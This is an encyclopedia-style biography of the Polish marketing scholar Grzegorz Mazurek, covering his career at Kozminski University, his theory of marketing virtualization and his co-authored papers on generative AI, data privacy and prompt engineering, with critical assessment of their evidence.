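# Grzegorz Mazurek: marketing scholar and rector of Kozminski University

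## Who is Grzegorz Mazurek, and how did he become a professor?

Grzegorz Mazurek (born 27 December 1976 in Przemyśl, south-eastern Poland) is a Polish professor of management and marketing. He has been rector, or head, of Kozminski University, a private business school in Warsaw, since September 2020, and his second four-year term runs until 2028. He first specialised in internet marketing. His later research concerns digital transformation, the change in how an organisation works and makes money when it adopts digital technology. Since 2023 he has also published on generative AI, systems such as ChatGPT that produce text or images on request.

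He holds several posts alongside the rectorship. On 20 January 2026, the shareholders of PKO Bank Polski, Poland's largest bank, appointed him to its supervisory board (PKO Bank Polski, 2026). According to *Grzegorz Mazurek*, a profile on the bank's website, he also sits on the Board of Trustees of the European Foundation for Management Development (EFMD), an international network of business schools and companies, and is its vice-president for Central and Eastern Europe. He has been president of the international advisory board of ISC Paris, a French business school, since 2020, according to the European Economic Congress' 2026 speaker profile, *Grzegorz Mazurek*. At Kozminski, he belongs to the Department of Marketing. *Prof. Grzegorz Mazurek* (2023), a profile by the education-technology company PCG Academia, lists him as director of CYBERMAN, the university's research centre for digital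 transformation.

Information about Mazurek's early career comes from short biographies published by institutions where he has been rector, a speaker or a board member. Such biographies are usually based on what the person supplies. They agree on the outline of his career but give few dates. Two mention his work as an assistant at a Dutch university, but none names a company that employed him before 2005. The title of professor, the last step in his academic career, is the only step that appears in a state document.

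### Kozminski University

Andrzej Koźmiński, a professor of management, founded the university in 1993 and was its first rector. The non-profit institution is named after his father, the economist Leon Koźmiński. Until 2008 its Polish name began with the words for "School of Entrepreneurship and Management", so Mazurek's publications from his first years there carry the initials WSPiZ. The university had about 7,500 students at the end of 2023. Management is its core subject, but it also teaches finance, law, economics, sociology and psychology.

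Business schools compete for international students partly through accreditation, in which an outside body sends reviewers to inspect a school and inspects it again before renewing its approval. The three most important accreditations are EQUIS, which is awarded by EFMD, and those of AACSB, an American association, and AMBA, which is based in London. EQUIS and AACSB accredit whole schools, while AMBA accredits MBA programmes. Fewer than one in a hundred business schools worldwide hold all three, which is known as triple accreditation. Kozminski University gained EQUIS in 1999, AMBA in 2008 and AACSB in 2011. Mazurek was already on the staff when it gained the last two, and he was responsible for its international accreditations as vice-rector for international relations from 2012 to 2020.

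### The Polish academic ranks

Some years after the doctorate, a Polish scholar may earn the habilitation, a higher degree that has no equivalent step in a British or American academic career. It is awarded for further research, and its holders write "dr hab." before their names. The title of professor ranks above both degrees. The President of Poland confers it for life, and the holder keeps it regardless of job.

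A university can employ someone as a professor who does not have the title of professor, and English-language biographies often confuse the post with the title. The podcast platform Hubhopper, for instance, introduces Mazurek as "a professor in the Marketing Department" and credits him with two books. Both came out in 2008, and his next monograph followed in 2012, so the text probably dates from the years between. He did not receive the title until 2020.

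Universities need state permission to award doctorates and habilitations. Kozminski University has been able to award doctorates in management since 1998 and habilitations since 2003, but Mazurek seems to have earned both of his degrees elsewhere. This slightly strengthens his academic record, since the university he now leads would not have examined him.

### Poznań, Tilburg and the doctorate

Mazurek studied at what is now the Poznań University of Economics and Business. According to Kozminski University's *Prof. Grzegorz Mazurek*, the main source for these years, a scholarship took him from Poznań to Tilburg University in the Netherlands for two years. He worked there as an assistant and earned his third master's degree. Kozminski University gives the subject of that degree as Organization and Marketing, while Hubhopper gives it as international business administration. Hubhopper lists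 the subjects of his Poznań degrees as international business and public relations. The two names for the Tilburg degree may refer to a programme and a specialisation within it, but neither biography confirms this.

He defended his doctorate in 2005 at the SGH Warsaw School of Economics, the country's oldest economics university. He seems to have returned from the Netherlands before that year. The university's English biography is ambiguous ("After returning to Poland in 2005, he defended his dissertation"), but Kozminski University (2024), a notice of his re-election as rector, more clearly gives 2005 as the date of the degree. He was also writing regularly for Polish marketing magazines by 2003, and in 2004 he presented research on Polish listed companies at a conference in Brno.

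The thesis dealt with how companies listed on the Warsaw Stock Exchange adapted to the "new economy". Around 2000 this was the usual name for business built on information technology and the internet, and Mazurek probably meant it that way, at least in part. Everything he published on listed companies in those years concerns their use of the web: the Brno paper was about how well they exploited their websites, a 2005 book chapter about their use of the internet for market research, and a 2006 article in the magazine *CEO* about their internet marketing. Kozminski University explains the phrase as the Polish economy after the transition from Communism, which is probably a mistake, or at best half of the meaning.

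### Work in business

Before his doctorate, according to Hubhopper, Mazurek spent seven years in managerial positions in the "interactive industry", meaning firms that build websites and run online advertising. PKO Bank Polski mentions his past experience in the financial and technology sectors, including projects to develop electronic banking. Neither source names an employer or gives a year, and it is unclear whether the banking projects were part of those seven years or of the consulting he did later as an academic.

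Mazurek is unlikely to have worked full-time for all seven years. If the period ended in 2005, it began in 1998, when he was 21, and probably included part of his studies in Poznań and perhaps the two years in Tilburg. Either he worked while he studied, as was common among Polish students at the time, or the figure is overstated.

There is little doubt that Mazurek had some kind of business career. Polish Science's *Professor Grzegorz Mazurek becomes the rector of the Kozminski University in Warsaw* (2020) quotes Koźmiński giving "his business experience" as one of the reasons the university chose Mazurek as rector in May 2020. Koźmiński had an interest in presenting the choice well, but he had also known Mazurek as a colleague for years.

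Mazurek's articles from the time are better evidence. The publication list on his university page contains 13 articles in trade periodicals between 2003 and 2005, eight of them in *Marketing w Praktyce* ("Marketing in Practice"), four in *Modern Marketing* and one in the bulletin of the Polish direct marketing association. These periodicals were for people who worked in marketing departments and agencies, and the article titles are practical. The two articles from 2003 cover the foundations of building a virtual community and how a company can use a community of consumers. In 2004 he wrote about whether online communities make money, how to measure public relations work, how to use a blog in marketing, viral image-building, company intranets and internet support for fast-moving consumer goods. He wrote the last of these with M. Lach and Ł. Lewandowski.

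The public relations articles covered a subject he had studied in Poznań. He was already writing about virtual communities in 2003, before Facebook opened in February 2004, and he later made blogs and virtual communities the subject of one of his first two books.

Twelve of the 13 articles on the list have the label "Inna", Polish for "other", which means that he wrote them under an unnamed affiliation other than Kozminski University. The labels are not entirely reliable. An article in the first issue of *Marketing w Praktyce* for 2005 has the university's old initials, although he joined the staff only in September of that year, while one in the fourth issue has the label "Inna". Someone may well have filled in the affiliations later. Still, the list supports the view that he worked in or close to the internet business and wrote for others in it while he finished a dissertation on a related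 subject.

### From senior assistant to professor

Mazurek joined the Department of Marketing at Kozminski University in September 2005 as a senior assistant, a junior teaching and research post. He rose to assistant professor and then associate professor, but the university does not give dates for these promotions.

He received his habilitation in 2012. Polish Science gives the institution only as "the University of Economics", a name shared by universities in Katowice, Kraków, Poznań and Wrocław. Poznań is the most likely, because the same sentence names it as the place where he studied, but this is a guess. Kozminski University's biography of him omits the habilitation. Also in 2012, he published a monograph on the virtualization of marketing, his term for moving marketing work into internet-based environments. This was probably his habilitation book, since Polish scholars in management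 commonly submitted one.

Mazurek received the title of professor eight years later. *Postanowienie Prezydenta Rzeczypospolitej Polskiej z dnia 11 maja 2020 r. nr 115.4.2020* (2020), published in the official gazette, Monitor Polski, on 18 June 2020, records President Andrzej Duda's decision to confer the title on 112 people under the 2018 higher education law. "Dr hab. Grzegorz Dariusz Mazurek" is number 74 on the list and one of seven people in the social sciences. The abbreviation before his name also confirms that he held the habilitation by then. So did all but one of the 112, which suggests that Poland rarely grants the title to anyone without that degree.

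The decision is dated 11 May 2020, and Kozminski University counts him as a full professor from that month. On 21 May, Polish Science reported his election as rector. The report gives his age as 44, but he was born on 27 December 1976 and was still 43. The writer perhaps subtracted his birth year from 2020.

### Teaching

Mazurek has taught at Kozminski University from bachelor's to doctoral level, mostly in marketing and its digital branches, and has designed much of the university's teaching in that field. In 2014 he created two master's programmes, Management in Virtual Environments and Master in Management (in Virtual Environments). "Virtual environments" meant the internet as a place where companies sell, communicate and organise work, not virtual reality. A casebook he edited in 2015, *Management in Virtual Environments*, shares its title with the first programme and includes chapters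 on the Polish online distributor cdp.pl and on the "Bank of Ideas" run by the bank BZ WBK.

In 2017 the university turned the second of these programmes into a Master in Digital Marketing. Two years later it added Digital Transformation, a course that Mazurek designed, to its master's programme in management. The new names reflect a change in his vocabulary, from "virtualization" in his 2012 monograph to "digital transformation" in his 2019 one.

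He also coordinates courses for working professionals, including postgraduate programmes in internet marketing, e-commerce and digital business transformation, and one for managers in "Industry 4.0", the use of connected digital systems in manufacturing. Kozminski University's older biography also lists an MBA called Kozminski MBA Digital. By 2026 the European Economic Congress listed him as coordinator of a Kozminski MBA in Digital Transformation and Artificial Intelligence, which appears to be the same programme under a longer name. The university says "hundreds" of people take these courses each year.

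A fuller version of Kozminski University's biography, also titled *Prof. Grzegorz Mazurek*, was apparently written early in his first term as rector. By then, he had supervised four doctoral students to completion and was supervising four more. Their subjects included personal brands on the internet, the role of privacy in customers' relations with brands, marketing automation, and artificial intelligence in marketing. He had also managed a European-funded research and teaching project worth 1.2 million złoty and three research projects funded by the Polish science ministry.

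### Visiting posts and consulting

Mazurek has been a visiting professor at three French business schools (ESCP, SKEMA and the École de Management de Normandie) and at universities in Lisbon, Nottingham, Reykjavik, Seoul and Lima. This list comes from Kozminski University, which doesn't give dates or lengths of stay, so it may include both whole semesters and single weeks of teaching. *Grzegorz Mazurek*, a profile by the Polish education foundation Perspektywy, is consistent with the list but less detailed, mentioning several universities in Europe as well as Peru and South Korea. In 2017 he completed a development programme at IESE Business School in Barcelona.

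He continued consulting after he entered academia, in what Hubhopper describes as e-business, e-marketing and e-government. Hubhopper and Kozminski University both list Nokia, Nikon, IKEA, Michelin, Mars and the publisher Egmont as clients. Hubhopper also lists the bank ING and the mail-order company Quelle, while the university adds the insurer PZU, the drug maker Polpharma, Vivus and the Polish Senate. Neither source describes what he did for any of them.

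## What did his research on marketing and digital transformation find?

Mazurek's main idea is that the internet shifts marketing work from a company's marketing department to customers, suppliers and outside agencies. He developed this idea, the "virtualization of marketing", mostly between 2010 and 2014. It is a theory, and the two English-language articles that explain it best contain no data of his own. His empirical papers, most of the later ones written with colleagues, deal with narrower subjects such as company blogs, employees' posts on social media and press coverage of chief executives.

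### Online communities and company blogs

By 2008 Mazurek had been writing about online communities for five years, mainly in trade magazines. That year he published two books: a practical guide to promotion on the internet, and *Blogi i wirtualne społeczności* ("Blogs and Virtual Communities"), on how companies could use blogs and online communities in marketing. In the second, he described Web 2.0, then the name for websites whose users supply much of the content, as a return to the internet's original features rather than a revolution.

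Polish marketing scholars were still using the book years later. Wyrwisz (2016) based a classification of company blogs on it. Gregor and Kaczorowska-Spychalska (2014), in *Blogi jako instrument strategii promocji on-line*, cited it on the importance of what customers say about products and recommend to each other, which affects a company's reputation and sales. They also edited a 2017 volume with a chapter by Mazurek, so they were not entirely independent of him.

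He was also interested in why companies did not use these tools. His 2008 conference study was titled "Corporate blog – innovative communication tool or another internet hype?" Kozminski University's publication list also includes a 2007 magazine article on the weaknesses of internet marketing, a 2009 paper on managers and employees who resisted blogs and similar tools inside companies, and a 2010 article on what kept small and medium-sized firms from using the internet in their marketing. In *Web 2.0 implications on marketing* (2009), Mazurek examined how marketers understood Web 2.0, how they used it and how widely.

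### The virtualization of marketing

The theory begins with a broad view of the internet. Mazurek (2011), in *Wirtualne środowisko i jego potencjał* ("The Virtual Environment and Its Potential"), described it as connected computers, as the people and organisations that use and develop the network together, and as the information they can get from it. On this view, a company that goes online gains a new advertising channel and also joins a network of other people and firms whose knowledge it can use.

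Mazurek (2012) argued in *Virtualization of Marketing* that most definitions of e-marketing covered only the transfer of familiar techniques to the internet and left out how a company organises its marketing and how well that marketing works. He defined virtualization as a process in which a company's activities come to be based on the virtual environment, depend on it or change because of it. He took its main components from Abbe Mowshowitz, a scholar of virtual organisations: the use of network technology, a greater role for intangible resources such as knowledge and relationships, and a less distinct boundary between the company and the outside world.

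He then adapted a scale for whole organisations that N. Venkatraman and John Henderson had published in 1998. His version has three levels, and at each one he describes a company's contact with customers, its marketing resources and the people who do the work.

| Level | Contact with customers | Marketing resources | Who does the marketing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The company communicates with customers online, in one or both directions | The marketing department owns most of what it uses | Mostly the company itself |
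| 2 | The company adapts products and service to individual customers | Information and technology become crucial and form part of a company-wide system | The company starts the work and gives some of it to other departments and outside partners |
| 3 | Customers form communities and help to sell | The company pools information and technology with suppliers and partners | A network of cooperating firms, in "virtual marketing teams" |

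At level 1, a hypothetical maker of running shoes opens a website and answers runners' questions on its forum, but its own marketing staff still plan and carry out every campaign. At level 2, runners can choose the sole and colours of their shoes. An outside agency handles the advertising, and the marketing staff use data from the sales and production departments as well as their own. By level 3, runners advise each other in an online community, report faults and suggest improvements. Some earn a commission when another runner buys through their link. The company plans campaigns jointly with a retailer and the maker of a training app, and much of the marketing department's job is now to keep this network working.

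Mazurek's text and table place some activities at different levels. Affiliate marketing, or selling through customers for a commission, is at level 2 in the text and level 3 in the table. Customised products are possible at level 1 in the text, but the table lists them at level 2. The general direction is clear enough, but anyone scoring real companies on the scale would first have to decide where these activities belong.

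Mazurek intended the framework partly for scoring companies, and hoped it would support quantitative studies of whether virtualization improves a company's market position. He wanted evidence of a higher return on investment, and thought gains in image or a loosely defined "innovativeness" would not be enough.

### How a network creates value

Mazurek's 2012 monograph, *Znaczenie wirtualizacji marketingu w sieciowym kreowaniu wartości*, connects virtualization with "network value creation", the idea that a company, its partners and its customers produce value together. He explained the connection in English in *Network Value Creation through Marketing* (Mazurek, 2014), which appeared in a journal published by his university. The paper starts by criticizing the value chain, a model that the Harvard strategy scholar Michael Porter published in 1985.

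Porter divided a company's work into activities that each add value to a product. The company receives materials, then makes, ships, sells and services the product, while departments such as personnel and technology support every stage. Mazurek thought this too linear for business on the internet. Finishing one stage before starting the next slows work, and strictly separating tasks makes them harder to redesign. The model also leaves little room for outside ideas. Marketing has a narrow operational role in it, and the customer merely receives the finished value.

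He acknowledged that Porter had also described a wider "value system", which includes the chains of suppliers, distributors and buyers. But he argued that the sequence remains, and that the buyer still gets value only when using the product.

He preferred an alternative, Value Chain 2.0, which Comtesse and Huang had proposed in 2008. Mazurek's contribution was to compare it with Porter's model element by element and explain each change. In Value Chain 2.0, production becomes "co-creation", in which customers help to design or improve the product. Communities of expert users take over part of the after-sales service. Sales rely on recommendations and commissions, and the company looks for new technology through crowdsourcing, an open call for ideas to a large group of people online.

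For the shoe company, this means a shoe can keep gaining value after someone buys it. A runner who explains in the forum how to lace it for a wide foot makes it more useful to other owners, at almost no cost to the company. The company also depends more on people it does not control. Mazurek gives the example of online shops, which can lose their customers' trust if an outside delivery firm performs badly.

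Some of the comparison goes too far. Mazurek writes that managing relations in virtual communities replaces human resources management, and that a company reduces its own infrastructure to a minimum. This might describe a small online business, but a shoe manufacturer still has to hire people and run or rent a factory.

The theory is also hard to test. In 2012 Mazurek asked for evidence measured as return on investment. In 2014 he counted trust, reputation, loyalty and knowledge as value alongside profit, and conceded that it is hard to tell which of a company's many online relationships create value. Both positions are reasonable, but a broader definition of value makes it easier to find some benefit in almost any project.

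The theory also assumes that customers want to take part. Mazurek returned to this in a 2018 article with O. Kolomiiets and M. Krzyżanowska on how willing customers are to help create value in the clothing industry.

Counting Mazurek's publications on virtualization overstates the amount of separate work. Between 2010 and 2013, he used "virtualization of marketing" in the titles of two book chapters, a conference paper, two journal articles and the monograph. *Virtual Marketing* (Mazurek, 2014), a chapter in an international handbook, begins with the same sentence as his 2014 article on value creation.

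The 2015 casebook, *Management in Virtual Environments*, applied these ideas to particular companies. Mazurek wrote or co-wrote three of the cases, the two about cdp.pl and BZ WBK and a third called "Partner Program – Extranet 2.0". An extranet is a private company network that outside partners can use, so it is a simple example of the shared resources in his theory.

### From virtualization to digital transformation

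Mazurek first used "digital transformation" in a title in 2017, for a chapter on what it means for marketing. He published a chapter on the Internet of Things, the connection of everyday objects to the internet, in 2018, and the book *Transformacja cyfrowa – perspektywa marketingu* ("Digital Transformation: A Marketing Perspective") in 2019.

His ideas probably changed less than the new term suggests. In 2014 he had already defined virtualization as the transformation of a business's concept, strategy and operations after its "confrontation with the virtual environment", which is close to the usual meaning of digital transformation. He also continued to approach the subject from marketing, as the book's subtitle indicates. The newer term had the advantage that managers and officials were using it too, whereas "virtualization" in computing already meant running several simulated computers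 on one machine.

His three articles on Industry 4.0, all written with K. Nosalska, extended this research to manufacturing. The first, published in 2018, was about the chemical industry. One of the two 2019 articles proposed marketing principles for Industry 4.0. The other, "Industry 4.0: Coherent Definition Framework with Technological and Organizational Interdependencies", was also written with R. Rządca and Z. Piątek. The four authors wanted a definition that covered a company's organisation as well as its machines and software, much as Mazurek had earlier wanted a definition of e-marketing that went beyond technique.

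### Empirical work with colleagues

Mazurek went from writing mostly alone to writing mostly with co-authors. Of the journal articles on the university's list, he was the sole author of 11 of the 15 from 2008 to 2012, but only one of the 15 from 2018 to 2021. Five of the later articles are about social media, four are about artificial intelligence, chatbots or personal data, and three are the ones on Industry 4.0.

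In his social media research, Mazurek worked most often with P. Korzyński and A. Górska. In 2020 he, Korzyński and M. Haenlein published "Leveraging employees as spokespeople in your HR strategy" in the *European Management Journal*, on how employees' posts about their company can help it attract new staff. This fits the older theory well, because people outside the marketing department again do part of its work. Mazurek had also written about recruitment in 2018, in a conference paper with D. Dobija, N. Roztocki and H. Weistroffer on what attracts the best information technology specialists to an employer.

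Other papers are about universities. In 2016 he and M. Kucia published an exploratory study of business schools' blogs and social media. In 2019 he, Korzyński and Górska published what they called a preliminary study of social media in the marketing of Polish universities. He knew the subject from his job as vice-rector, which included responsibility for Kozminski University's marketing.

Mazurek co-wrote two papers on academics' use of social media, both published online in 2020. He wrote "Social Networking Sites and Researcher's Success", which appeared in print in 2022, with Górska, Korzyński and S. Silva. In the other, he, Górska, Korzyński and F. Pucciarelli studied whether social media help international research teams start working together.

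Górska and Mazurek then studied Polish companies in "The effect of the CEO media coverage on corporate brand equity" (2021). Brand equity is the extra value a company gets from a well-known and trusted name. Cause and effect are hard to separate in this kind of research. Media coverage of a chief executive may strengthen a brand, but journalists also pay more attention to the heads of companies that are already well known. Similarly, researchers may attract more followers because they are successful.

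### Books and the textbook award

Up to 2021, the university lists four books that Mazurek wrote and five that he edited or co-edited.

| Year | Book | Role |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | *Promocja w internecie* ("Promotion on the Internet") | Author |
| 2008 | *Blogi i wirtualne społeczności* ("Blogs and Virtual Communities") | Author |
| 2010 | *E-marketing – kompendium dla menedżerów* ("E-marketing: A Compendium for Managers") | Editor |
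| 2012 | *Znaczenie wirtualizacji marketingu w sieciowym kreowaniu wartości* ("The Importance of Marketing Virtualization in Network Value Creation") | Author |
| 2015 | *Management in Virtual Environments* | Editor |
| 2016 | *The Impact of the Digital World on Management and Marketing* | Editor, with Jolanta Tkaczyk |
| 2017 | *Czas internacjonalizacji II* ("Time for Internationalization II") | Editor, with Bianka Siwińska |
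| 2018 | *E-marketing. Planowanie – narzędzia – praktyka* ("E-marketing: Planning, Tools, Practice") | Editor and co-author |
| 2019 | *Transformacja cyfrowa* ("Digital Transformation") | Author |

According to Kozminski University, the Polish Academy of Sciences honoured the 2018 textbook *E-marketing* (Mazurek, 2018) in early 2020 as a leading textbook in management and quality sciences, the official Polish name for the discipline. Mazurek edited the book, wrote the introduction and co-wrote the chapter on strategy with Konrad Zach. He also co-wrote the chapters on interactive services, websites, online advertising and the future of e-marketing. Other contributors covered consumers, market research, measurement and law.

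### Grants and citations

The 1.2 million złoty project that Mazurek managed received money from the Foundation for the Development of the Education System, which runs European education programmes in Poland, and from the Scholarship and Training Fund. In April 2024 Kozminski University described him as the leader of a grant from Opus, a competitive funding scheme of the National Science Centre, Poland's main public funder of basic research. The university did not give the grant's subject or value.

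Its older profile, from about 2021, lists 936 Google Scholar citations and an h-index of 15, meaning 15 of his publications had at least 15 citations each. The April 2024 notice gives an h-index of 24 but does not name the database. If that figure is also from Google Scholar, his work gained citations quickly over about three years. His marketing research may account for only part of the increase, because he co-wrote several papers on generative AI in 2023, when interest in ChatGPT was growing fast.

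## What has he written and said about artificial intelligence?

Mazurek began publishing on artificial intelligence (AI) in 2019, three years before OpenAI released ChatGPT. His early papers are about how companies use AI in marketing and persuade customers to share personal data. Since 2023 he has written mainly about generative AI, usually in teams of four to nine. His 2023 essay on AI and law is the best guide to his own opinions because he wrote it alone.

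He also directs CYBERMAN, the Center for Research on Digital Transformation of Economy and Society. It is unclear how much of his AI research comes from the centre. Two of the 2023 papers list him under the Department of Marketing, and the essay lists him as rector.

### Marketing and chatbots before ChatGPT

In *Marketing and Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Jarek and Mazurek asked which kinds of AI marketers were using and how it affected their work. They collected examples from three marketing news sites (Marketing Week, Adweek and WARC) and checked each one against the company's website or a press release. Their table has 35 entries: 13 on decision-making, 10 on image recognition, 7 on text, 3 on robots and vehicles, and 2 on voice.

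The Polish examples include ING Bank Śląski, whose mobile app had an assistant that answered customers' questions, and the online shops iperfumy.pl and kontigo.pl, which adjusted their prices to a shopper's purchases, browsing or phone. The example closest to generative AI is a campaign for the Toyota Mirai car. Computers analysed texts and YouTube videos to learn which style a target group preferred, then produced almost a thousand adverts for different Facebook users, with people approving the final wording.

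Jarek and Mazurek found AI in use across all four parts of the "marketing mix": product, price, promotion and place (sales and distribution). But companies mostly used it in day-to-day operations and as one-off trials, perhaps because it was expensive and the results were uncertain. Jarek and Mazurek expected marketing departments to hire people with data science skills, and creative and strategic work to matter more once AI took over routine tasks.

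This method can show that a use of AI existed, but not how common it was. Trade journalists look for novelty, and a press release contains only what the company wants to say about itself. The authors' statement that marketers "widely" used text and image recognition therefore goes beyond their evidence. They did acknowledge that the effect on business still needed measuring.

Their description of cautious experiments is out of date, since a marketer with an ordinary chatbot can now produce a thousand versions of an advert in an afternoon. The prediction about creative work is also less secure than it looked in 2019, because generative AI can write advertising copy and make images.

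In the same year, Mazurek was the last of five authors on *In bot we trust* (Przegalinska, Ciechanowski and colleagues, 2019), which proposed a new way to measure a chatbot's performance. He and his colleagues argued that successful conversations depend above all on trust. They combined neuroscientific methods with text mining, using Tribefinder, their own system for classifying the content of messages by machine learning. The paper's contribution is mainly this method, which they hoped would help companies build better chatbots.

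In 2019, Mazurek and his co-authors treated trust as something a good chatbot should earn. By 2023, he and other co-authors worried that people trusted chatbots too much.

### Personal data

AI systems for marketing need data about customers. In *What if you ask and they say yes?*, Mazurek and Małagocka (2019) argued that consumers are more willing to disclose personal data than companies think. They used empirical studies and business examples to explain when people agree, which depends largely on what they call the three Ts: transparency, type of data and trust.

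They also discussed rewards and "contextual integrity", the idea that people judge a use of their data by the setting in which they gave it. For example, a runner may happily tell a shoe shop about an old knee injury but object if the shop tells an insurer.

The article advises managers who want more data, which it compares to fuel and treats as a source of competitive advantage. Its findings are less reassuring for customers, who may agree to share data in return for a discount without knowing what the company will do with it.

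Kozminski University lists a second article by the same pair, published in 2019 in the *Journal of Management Analytics*, on how people perceive privacy and data protection as AI develops. In 2022 they published a chapter on personalising higher education, from prospective students to alumni.

### ChatGPT and management theory

Mazurek and seven colleagues from Poland, Austria and Lithuania submitted their first paper on ChatGPT on 19 February 2023, less than three months after the chatbot's release. The *Central European Management Journal*, whose editor-in-chief was the paper's lead author, accepted it nine days later. Mazurek and his colleagues call the paper an opinion piece and say it has no empirical data, which makes the quick acceptance less surprising but also limits the paper's value as evidence.

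In *Generative artificial intelligence as a new context for management theories* (2023), Korzynski, Mazurek and colleagues argued that researchers should re-examine established theories because generative AI changes the conditions in which managers work. One such theory is Herbert Simon's theory of bounded rationality. Simon held that people rarely make the best possible decision because they have limited time, information and mental capacity. Mazurek and his colleagues thought ChatGPT could ease these limits by finding information and setting out the options clearly.

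They made a similar case for knowledge management, which covers how an organisation collects, analyses and shares what its people know. Ikujiro Nonaka and Hirotaka Takeuchi's influential theory distinguishes explicit knowledge, which people have put into words, from tacit knowledge, such as an experienced salesperson's sense of when a customer is about to leave, and holds that knowledge grows as people convert one kind into the other. Mazurek and his co-authors suggested that ChatGPT could help with every stage of this process, for instance by giving teams in different places somewhere to exchange what they know.

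The rest of the paper applies the same approach to customer service, staff management and administration. Chatbots could answer customers at any hour, screen job applications and recommend training. The authors distinguished automation, in which a machine takes over a task, from augmentation, in which a person and a machine do it together. They expected companies to automate structured tasks, such as filling out invoices, and use augmentation for more complex problems.

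Many of the practical suggestions have come true, and companies now use generative AI for all these purposes. The theoretical claims are harder to assess, because the authors mostly named a theory and described how ChatGPT might be relevant to it. When they discussed decision-making, they treated the chatbot as a source of better information and did not consider what happens when its answers are wrong. They also predicted that older people would be less willing to use generative AI in decisions, and wrote that men like new technologies because men are more likely than women to be innovative. They based these claims on research from 2003 to 2012 about other technologies.

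In 2023 Mazurek also co-wrote a theoretical paper on generative AI in manufacturing with eight others. A year later he co-wrote "Generative AI as source of change of knowledge management paradigm" with D. Kaczorowska-Spychalska, N. Kotula and Ł. Sułkowski. The first paper's title presents generative AI as a new context for old theories, while the second more boldly presents it as the source of a new paradigm in knowledge management.

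### Seven risks of generative AI

Nearly the same team wrote a companion paper on the drawbacks, *The dark side of generative artificial intelligence* (Wach, Duong and colleagues, 2023). They reviewed academic articles, the professional press and websites, and grouped the dangers they found into seven risks. They collected no new data and described their work as exploratory. They also asked ChatGPT for a catchier title and chose one that closely resembles its first suggestion.

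| Risk | What could go wrong | Proposed remedies |
|---|---|---|
| No regulation of the AI market | Nobody is clearly liable for harmful answers, and a few companies dominate | Regulation to protect competition, privacy and intellectual property |
| Poor quality, disinformation, deepfakes and bias | Managers act on false information, and propagandists produce convincing text | Better training data, user feedback, fact-checking and human spot checks |
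| Job losses | Companies automate tasks and need fewer workers | Retraining, job placement and income support |
| Loss of privacy | Companies build detailed profiles of people, and criminals fake their images | Data protection, openness about data use and regular security reviews |
| Manipulation and weaker ethics | People follow a chatbot's advice without noticing its influence, and companies pass off its text as their own | Disclosure of AI use, human control and staff training |
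| Wider inequality | Poorer countries and slower companies fall further behind | Money and technical help for poorer countries, and training in digital skills |
| Technostress, or stress caused by technology | Employees feel overloaded, insecure or unable to switch off | Training, realistic expectations and limits on use outside working hours |

Some of the best evidence in the review concerns manipulation, and it shows the danger of judging a chatbot by how much people trust it. The review cites a 2023 experiment by Krügel and others in which ChatGPT's advice influenced people's moral judgements more than they realised, even when they knew the advice came from AI.

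The evidence on jobs is weaker. The authors cite one forecast that AI will replace about 77% of China's employed workforce within 20 years, and an OECD estimate that occupations at the highest risk of automation account for about 28% of employment in its member countries. They also cite researchers who expect AI to change jobs more than it removes them. These figures measure different things, and the authors do not choose between them.

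They followed the OECD in placing construction, farming and fishing among the occupations at greatest risk, and law, education and management among the safer ones. That ranking fits robots better than generative AI such as ChatGPT, which has made its fastest progress in writing, programming and other office work.

The first risk on the list has also changed, because the AI market no longer lacks comprehensive rules, at least in Europe. The European Union's AI Act came into force in August 2024 and is taking effect in stages. The warnings about deepfakes, copyright disputes and plagiarism have held up well.

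The paper contains factual mistakes. It dates the creation of ChatGPT to 2018, the year of OpenAI's first GPT model, but ChatGPT came out in November 2022. It also says that authorities in the Italian region of Marche temporarily banned ChatGPT. Italy's data protection authority restricted it nationwide in March 2023, and the similarity between "March" and "Marche" may explain the mistake.

The review covers harms to customers, workers and companies. It does not discuss AI-assisted cyberattacks, weapons, AI's energy use or the possibility that people could lose control of advanced AI systems, though it does call in general terms for keeping AI tools under human control. It ends by supporting the continued development of generative AI, with regulation.

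Mazurek's share of the paper was 12%, for drafting and revisions. Krzysztof Wach of the Krakow University of Economics had the largest share, 16%, and was the only author credited with the concept. The authors do not say who wrote which section. The privacy section cites Mazurek and Małagocka's second 2019 article for its advice that people protect their personal information online, and the ethics section cites Mazurek's essay on law. He may have worked on either section, but the list of seven risks is the whole team's work.

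### Prompt engineering as a skill

Prompt engineering is the practice of writing instructions, called prompts, that get better results from an AI system. Korzynski, Mazurek and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence prompt engineering as a new digital competence*, argued that it is a skill for people in general as well as for programmers. Prompts are written in ordinary language, and users improve them by reading the answer and trying again.

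To support this, they compared prompt engineering with DigComp, a European framework of digital skills for citizens. Their table marks where prompt engineering overlaps with 22 competences, from searching for information to solving technical problems, but they do not explain the entries. A study they cite by Zamfirescu-Pereira and others gives a better reason to teach the skill. It found that people without AI expertise often wrote prompts unsystematically and drew overly general conclusions from a few attempts.

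The four authors summarised their advice in the acronym AI PROMPT:

- **A**rticulate the instruction.
- **I**ndicate the parts of the prompt.
- **P**rovide context and cues for where the answer should begin or end.
- **R**efine the wording to avoid ambiguity.
- **O**ffer feedback and examples.
- **M**anage the interaction, for instance by asking for counterarguments.
- **T**rack the length of the text and the complexity of the task.

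One of their examples compares two requests for an explanation of prompt engineering. The first asks for a brief answer "without unnecessary details". The second asks for three to five sentences suitable for a high school student, which gives the AI system a specific length and audience.

The advice is sensible, but Korzynski and colleagues did not test it. They write that they "demonstrated" how good prompts improve results, but they offer a literature review and some examples. A test would have compared answers to prompts written with and without the AI PROMPT rules. Pamela Krzypkowska of Microsoft Poland was a co-author, and all three real business applications in the table of sample tasks come from Microsoft's own customer stories, which are marketing material and therefore poor evidence that the techniques work.

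Parts of the paper soon became outdated. The authors told readers to keep a prompt and its answer within about 4,096 tokens (the small pieces of text that a model processes), but leading models now accept hundreds of thousands. The authors also expected prompt engineers to hold an "essential position" in AI and mentioned salaries of up to $335,000. Prompt engineering has instead become part of many other jobs, and newer models need less careful wording.

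This supports the paper's main idea better than it supports the forecast about a new profession. Education researchers still treat prompting as a general skill. *Prompt Engineering as an AI Literacy Competence* (2025) places it within AI literacy, and *Prompt Engineering as a Key Competence in Education* (Davlatova and Speranskaya, 2026) discusses how to assess it.

### Law, ethics and human responsibility

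Mazurek gave his opinion of ChatGPT in *Artificial Intelligence, Law, and Ethics* (2023), a four-page essay in *Krytyka Prawa*, a law journal published by Kozminski University. He argued that universities should teach students to use such tools openly and ethically. He thought the ChatGPT bans in public schools in New York and Seattle would not last, and that teachers could not enforce them for homework or theses.

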